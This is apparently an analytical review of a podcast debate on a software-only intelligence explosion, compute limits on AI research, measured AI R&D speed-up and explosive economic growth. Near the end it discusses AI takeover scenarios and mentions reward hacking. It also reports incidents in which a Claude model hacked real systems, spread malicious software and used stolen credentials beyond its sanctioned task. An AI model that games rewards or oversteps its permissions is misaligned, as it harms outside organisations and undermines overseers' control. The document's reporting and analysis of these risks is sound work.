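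But in his next sentence, Patel gave an incompatible version of the result, saying that the researchers had a tenth of the compute and their progress "only goes down one third". Taken literally, that leaves two-thirds of their progress and gives an exponent of 0.18. If he meant that progress falls *to* a third, the exponent is 0.48.

Erdil objected that a researcher with little compute still benefits from what others discover with more, and that nobody has seen what happens when the whole industry has 30 times less. Besiroglu said that some AI companies give different amounts of compute to teams of different sizes, and that he would love to see the results. He added that they wouldn't change his mind much, because companies avoid very unbalanced combinations of compute and team size, which are the cases that matter.

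The formula supports him on this. The survey's answer also fits an elasticity of 0.5, if compute has a weight of about 7%. Both versions give a tenfold speed-up when researchers work 30 times faster. With 1,000 times the effort, however, the speed-up is about 107 if the elasticity is 1, but only 14 if it is 0.5, with a limit of 14.5. So we couldn't learn from even a perfectly accurate survey whether an explosion would keep going.

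### Evidence from companies' spending

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from the way companies buy compute and hire people. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies respond by using much more compute per researcher, the two inputs replace each other easily.

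Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 using the raw amounts of compute, which is high enough to make an explosion plausible. When they allowed for the growing size of the experiments that researchers need, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers don't help without extra experiments.

The data aren't good enough to show which of these results is right. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what goes to training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of large experiments a company could run therefore never changes in their data. They warn that this could make the estimate near zero badly wrong.

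Two studies from 2026 looked at other limits. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also considers shortages of data, of compute for training and running models, and of human labour if AI can do only some parts of research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* sets aside compute for experiments and training and examines when AI can replace human researchers. It separates making AI cheaper to run from making it able to do more kinds of work. This distinction matters for Patel's argument because a hundred times as many copies of GPT-4 would still have been unable to do most of a researcher's job, and the parts left to people would have delayed the rest.

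### The odds they gave

When Patel asked how likely a software-only explosion would be if AGI arrived in 2027, Besiroglu said "quite high". With so little time to build more chips, AGI by then would have to come largely from better software. His doubts about an explosion therefore depend partly on his long timeline.

In his essay, Erdil gave about a 10% chance that, within the next decade, AI algorithms would improve ten times faster for at least a few months in a row while the stock of compute no more than doubles. Kokotajlo's survey suggests the same tenfold speed-up for researchers who work 30 times faster.

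Erdil called his arguments "not very strong" and thought an explosion about as likely as not if they failed. His overall estimate of 10% therefore implies that he gave them only about a 20% chance of failing, which is a lot of confidence in arguments he considered weak. His later estimate of around 20% before 2029 is higher and covers a much shorter period, though he may not have meant exactly the same event.

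Critics of the essay replied that he had neglected how fast and capable AIs might become. A company can pay extra to run a model ten times faster, and it would do so first where speed is most valuable, probably in AI research. Research could then accelerate long before AI was cheap enough to do all remote work. They also thought it would be an odd coincidence if companies today had just enough researchers for their chips, so that adding more would hardly help.

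Erdil argues in part that a researcher's job is as messy as other office jobs, so AI shouldn't automate it much earlier than it automates them. The evidence since then is mostly against him on this. AI now seems to be speeding up research considerably, even though it still falls short as a general employee.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

Earlier attempts to measure this gave very different answers. In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cited a METR study in which AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought these figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about four times, on average. Kokotajlo settled on an estimate of two times.

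METR then studied a whole company, Anthropic, where it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, at least on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

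The main evidence is an index that combines many test scores into one number. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that the index grew by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year since, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included other developers' models, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low.

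METR didn't think faster growth in training compute explained the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this properly because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted that evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

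Lifland and colleagues combined METR's two estimates and concluded that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of an extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an effect that large by November was below 4% under even the most aggressive of their models.

METR's report was the biggest reason for their 2027 forecast. One of their methods linearly extrapolates the recent improvement in models' research taste (their judgment about which experiments to run) and gives July or September 2027. Another keeps only the simulation runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026, and gives February 2027. That date moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May.

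Erdil had written that popular arguments for timelines well under ten years depend on a software-only explosion suddenly accelerating progress roughly tenfold. The straight-line forecast requires only that progress continue at its present pace, which AI has already helped to raise.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She had no part in METR's assessment and saw only the public version. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Patel has moved in the same direction and now expects superintelligence by 2030.

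Anthropic did not make its progress on a fixed supply of chips, so a speed-up of 1.7 times is not a small software-only explosion. But it can help test how far compute limits research. If progress is proportional to research output, the inputs have equal weight and the elasticity is 0.5, then AI has already multiplied research effort nearly sixfold, and no further increase could take the speed-up past 2. If the elasticity is 1, AI has multiplied effort only about threefold, and the speed-up has no ceiling. A speed-up well above 2 would rule out the first, more pessimistic case. If the speed-up stalls near 2 while the models keep getting better, Erdil and Besiroglu will have much stronger evidence that compute limits research than they had in 2025.

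## Growth across the whole economy, and who would control it

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that chips hold back AI research only while the supply of chips is fixed. Once AI can do most jobs, they say, it can also help build chip factories, power plants and whatever else the research needs, and they expect the whole economy to then grow very fast. This is why they dislike the term "intelligence explosion". Besiroglu opened the episode by comparing it to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines supplied far more physical power, but farming, transport, law and finance also changed in the same period, and people moved to the cities.

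Erdil's example was the light bulb. The idea that a hot object glows is simple, but Edison had to try many filaments to find one that lasted and wasted little energy as heat. Then he had to build power stations and lines, because American homes in about 1880 had no electricity. Besiroglu made a similar point about solar panels. Nobody had a sketch of the 2025 panel twenty years earlier, because manufacturers found many of the improvements by making panels. He added that an inventor needs suppliers and enough customers to repay the cost of development. So labour, capital, data, supply chains and demand have to grow together.

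Such a broad change can still be fast. Erdil thinks growth is slow today because people supply the labour and most of the discoveries, and the population can't grow quickly. Companies could add AI workers as fast as they could build chips and power plants.

### Two calculations

Erdil told Patel that the elasticity of output is about 0.6 for labour and 0.3 for capital (buildings, machines and equipment), so 1% more capital adds about 0.3% to output. Doubling capital alone raises output by 23% (a factor of 2^0.3), while doubling both labour and capital raises it by 87% (2^0.9). Erdil considers China's rapid growth a useful but incomplete comparison, because China accumulated capital without a huge increase in its workforce. Mowshowitz replies that China did in effect gain workers, by moving people out of very unproductive jobs.

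Since doubling both inputs gives slightly less than double the output, growth from reinvestment alone would gradually slow. Better technology can make up the difference. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines explosive growth as a year in which world output is more than 30% above its highest level in any earlier year. In the paper's model, growth keeps accelerating if the combined elasticity of all the inputs that investment can increase, plus a measure of how readily research raises productivity, is more than 1. The paper puts the research measure at 0.32. The sum is 0.9 + 0.32 = 1.22 with AI workers, but only 0.3 + 0.32 = 0.62 without them, because investment can then increase only capital.

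Besiroglu estimated the speed of growth from the price of a chip. NVIDIA's H100 costs about $30,000 and, on one rough estimate, does about as many calculations per second as a human brain. If it could run software as efficient as the brain's, it could do work worth $50,000 to $100,000 a year at US wages. It would earn back its price in about four to seven months, and its owner could then buy more chips. This gave Besiroglu a doubling time of around a year for the economy. Growth of 30% a year means doubling every 2.6 years, so the economy could still grow that fast with some delays.

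However, the brain may do ten times as many calculations. Each AI worker would then need $300,000 worth of chips and take three to six years to earn back their cost, and Erdil and Besiroglu thought explosive growth unlikely in that case at 2023 prices. They expected the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years, which would offset the tenfold increase in a little over eight years. The argument is also weak on wages, because AI workers compete with each other as they multiply, and each will earn less unless factories and other capital grow with them.

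Actual earnings were much lower. In his April 2025 essay, Erdil estimated that the AI industry took in about $10,000 a year for each H100 or its equivalent, and that this figure had not grown since ChatGPT, even though the models had improved enormously. At that rate, a chip takes three years to earn back its price, before electricity. The 2023 paper allows another $10,000 a year for electricity, which would use up all the revenue. Erdil's average covers all data-centre chips, including those companies use for training, so chips serving customers must have earned more. Still, AI would have needed to earn five to ten times as much per chip to match Besiroglu's example.

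### Faster in one place, or slower everywhere

Patel first suggested his guests were too cautious, arguing that AIs could build a new Shenzhen of robot factories in the desert, which would build more factories and grow by 10,000% a year while ordinary businesses like McDonald's carried on as before. Erdil found this much more plausible than a software-only explosion because it includes hardware. But chipmakers buy materials and parts from all over the world, and he thought duplicating their supply chain in one place would cost more than expanding the existing one. An isolated economy would also lack the data that companies collect when many people use their products. He accepted that the smallest workable isolated economy might be much smaller than the world economy, though probably bigger than one city. He expected growth to differ between countries mainly because of their regulations, and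 thought the United States could grow explosively even if no other country adopted AI.

Patel then argued the opposite case, starting with the economist Tyler Cowen's example that most of sub-Saharan Africa still lacks reliable clean water, although the intelligence needed to provide it isn't scarce. Besiroglu and Erdil agreed, and said the example counts against the idea that "geniuses in a data center" will transform the economy by themselves. But sub-Saharan Africa isn't short of workers either, so the example is also a problem for a theory in which growth comes from abundant labour. Erdil answered that countries with poor institutions would fall behind and others would go first, as Britain and the Netherlands did in the Industrial Revolution.

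Cowen also relies on an effect named after the economist William Baumol. When some sectors become much more productive, their products get cheap, and the slow sectors make up a growing share of the economy and hold back total growth. Besiroglu accepted this but complained that economists seldom quantify it. He and Erdil had done so in 2023. Suppose AI does some tasks almost without limit, and everyone who used to do them moves to the remaining tasks, which are a fraction f of the total. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output rises by a factor of 1/f². If it is zero, so that the scarcest task limits output, output still rises by a factor of 1/f, because more people now do the remaining work.

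| Share of tasks AI can't do | Output at elasticity 0.5 | Output at elasticity 0 | Growth per year if the change takes ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 times | 10 times | 26% to 58% |
| 25% | 16 times | 4 times | 15% to 32% |
| 50% | 4 times | 2 times | 7% to 15% |

Baumol's effect therefore doesn't rule out explosive growth, but could prevent it if AI leaves half of all tasks to people or if the change takes several decades. Erdil and Besiroglu say they have no good estimate of the share of tasks that would be left to people. They also calculated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers.

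Patel's next objection was O-ring production, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In this model, output is many inputs multiplied together, so one worthless input ruins the whole. Besiroglu found the model surprisingly optimistic, because as long as no input is zero, improving the others can raise output without limit. When Patel asked what happens if people contribute nothing or do harm, Besiroglu asked why they would still be involved. This is a good answer once AI can do every step, but until then a company can't remove the people it depends on.

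Erdil thought regulation was the strongest objection, since countries have refrained from human cloning. He said one could reasonably put a 10 to 20% chance on global rules preventing explosive growth. The 2023 paper calls this outcome "unlikely" and notes that England failed to contain its industrial technology. England restricted the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s, but smugglers got both out anyway. However, England was trying to keep an advantage for itself, so its failure is weak evidence about whether countries could agree to hold back together. The paper adds that large, visible failures of AI systems might frighten people into acting.

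Mowshowitz found it odd that the guests spent much of the first hour arguing that better reasoning would not do much for the economy, and then forecast growth of 30%. He thinks good reasoning removes most other bottlenecks. The guests' two claims don't contradict each other, because they expect growth to come from a vast number of AI workers who needn't be geniuses. But those workers would have to manage, engineer and invent as well as people do, which takes a lot of reasoning. Erdil also agreed with Patel that a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would do much more for growth than a million average people. It seems to follow that smarter AI would speed up growth, and the guests give this too little weight.

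Mowshowitz did praise one of Erdil's replies. Economists often ask how much more valuable a haircut or a restaurant meal can get. Erdil pointed out that this is an objection to a *level* of output, which the economy would eventually reach even at 3% growth a year, whereas he was forecasting the *rate* of growth.

### The economy in late 2026

So far, growth looks ordinary. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts US growth at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second. That is strong, but growth also reached 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and then fell to 0.2% by the end of that year, as Brown (2026) shows in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. Explosive growth would be about seven times the latest rate, sustained for a full year across the whole world.

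Businesses are buying the equipment. In *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, Wiseman (2026) reports the first official estimates that investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6%. But building data centres adds to output before AI does any work in them, so these figures are better evidence of how much companies expect from AI than of how much they already use it. Corporate profits rose by $206.0 billion in the third quarter, less than the $384.0 billion rise in the second, but these figures cover every industry.

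These figures neither refute nor support Erdil, who expects no great acceleration until AI has automated much of the economy. Such a forecast is hard to test in advance because ordinary growth is consistent with it until growth takes off.

### Sharing an economy with AIs

The guests expect AIs to eventually do most of the work and receive almost all the income. Erdil agreed that AIs could then take over if they all decided to, but he saw little reason for them to try. He compared them to the United States, which could easily invade Guatemala but doesn't because it would gain little. He also argued that AIs would have developed within human laws and markets, and would be worse off if they undermined them. Mowshowitz asks why AIs that already had nearly everything wouldn't take the rest.

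Patel answered that the East India Company had relied on Indian labour and trade and still taken over India. Hernán Cortés had to fight off a Spanish force that came to arrest him and still conquered Mexico, so divisions among AIs might not protect people. Besiroglu replied that conflicting values alone don't cause wars, and that usually the two sides also misjudge each other's strength or refuse to bargain over something they hold sacred. He expected a negotiated settlement, but Patel pointed out that people could lose control through one. Besiroglu thought that would be much less worrying if it happened peacefully, and Erdil doubted that biological humans would be making the important decisions in a million years anyway.

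Erdil was optimistic mainly because today's AIs seem to have good preferences. Patel brought up reward hacking, in which models cheat to get a high score, sometimes after openly planning to do so in their reasoning. Erdil compared these models to students who find the answers on the back of the test.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes behaviour that is harder to excuse. In four incidents during security exercises, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems after a misconfiguration gave the models internet access. In the worst one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic concluded that the model had explained away evidence that its surroundings were real and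 had pursued its task recklessly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the same model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

In the four incidents, Anthropic found no concealment, no coordination between AIs and no goals beyond the task. The incidents are therefore only weak evidence that AIs want to take over, but they are a strong reason not to rely on AIs having good preferences. In a simulated version of the worst incident, newer models acted harmfully about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5.

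### The case for speed

Patel asked why anyone should want to hurry. Erdil expected enormous wealth and new medicines. He thought wages would rise at first, while AI did only part of each job, and fall later, but that by then people would own a great deal of capital. Mowshowitz doubts that they could keep it, since property rights have never been secure over the long term.

Erdil also said each year of delay might cause 100 million people alive today to die, and perhaps 150 or 200 million. At $10 million a life, a value sometimes used in rich countries, 100 million deaths come to $1,000 trillion. But Statistics Times (2025), using United Nations figures, puts deaths from all causes at about 63 million in 2025, and the UN projects a peak of 122.9 million in 2100. So even an AI that immediately ended all death would at present save far fewer than 100 million people a year, and Erdil's higher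 figures exceed the UN projection for every year of this century.

Even 63 million deaths would be an immense loss, and Erdil argued that only someone who gives great weight to the distant future could accept it. That doesn't follow, because a delay could also save people alive today. The world had about 8.2 billion people in 2025, according to Our World in Data (2023), so 63 million is roughly 0.8% of them. If a year's delay lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.8 percentage points, it would save more people alive today than would die because of it. With Erdil's figure of 100 million deaths, the threshold is 1.2 points.

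The argument therefore depends on whether delay makes AI safer, and Erdil had a separate reason to doubt that. He said that if researchers had paused in 2016 and worked only with that year's computers, they would have discovered none of the methods that now help align AI with the goals its developers intend. Anthropic's experience partly supports him, because its alignment audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, which it discovered by searching records of security exercises it had given to powerful models. Yet Anthropic concluded that developers should pace their work so that safety research can keep up.

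Besiroglu thought that much of the disagreement about growth and safety depended on how much reasoning can achieve without contact with the world. People who think it can achieve a lot expect AIs to transform technology from inside a data centre, and careful planning now to make the result safer. He and Erdil think that AIs will need experiments, factories and customers, and that most of today's plans will look silly later. Erdil's example was the British government, which expected more casualties from bombing in the first few weeks of the Second World War than Britain suffered in all six years. Patel replied that a single night of firebombing in Tokyo killed 84,000 people. If Besiroglu is right about the limits of reasoning, his own growth forecast deserves caution too, since it comes from economic models that nobody has tested under such conditions. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledged this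 in 2023, when they put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.
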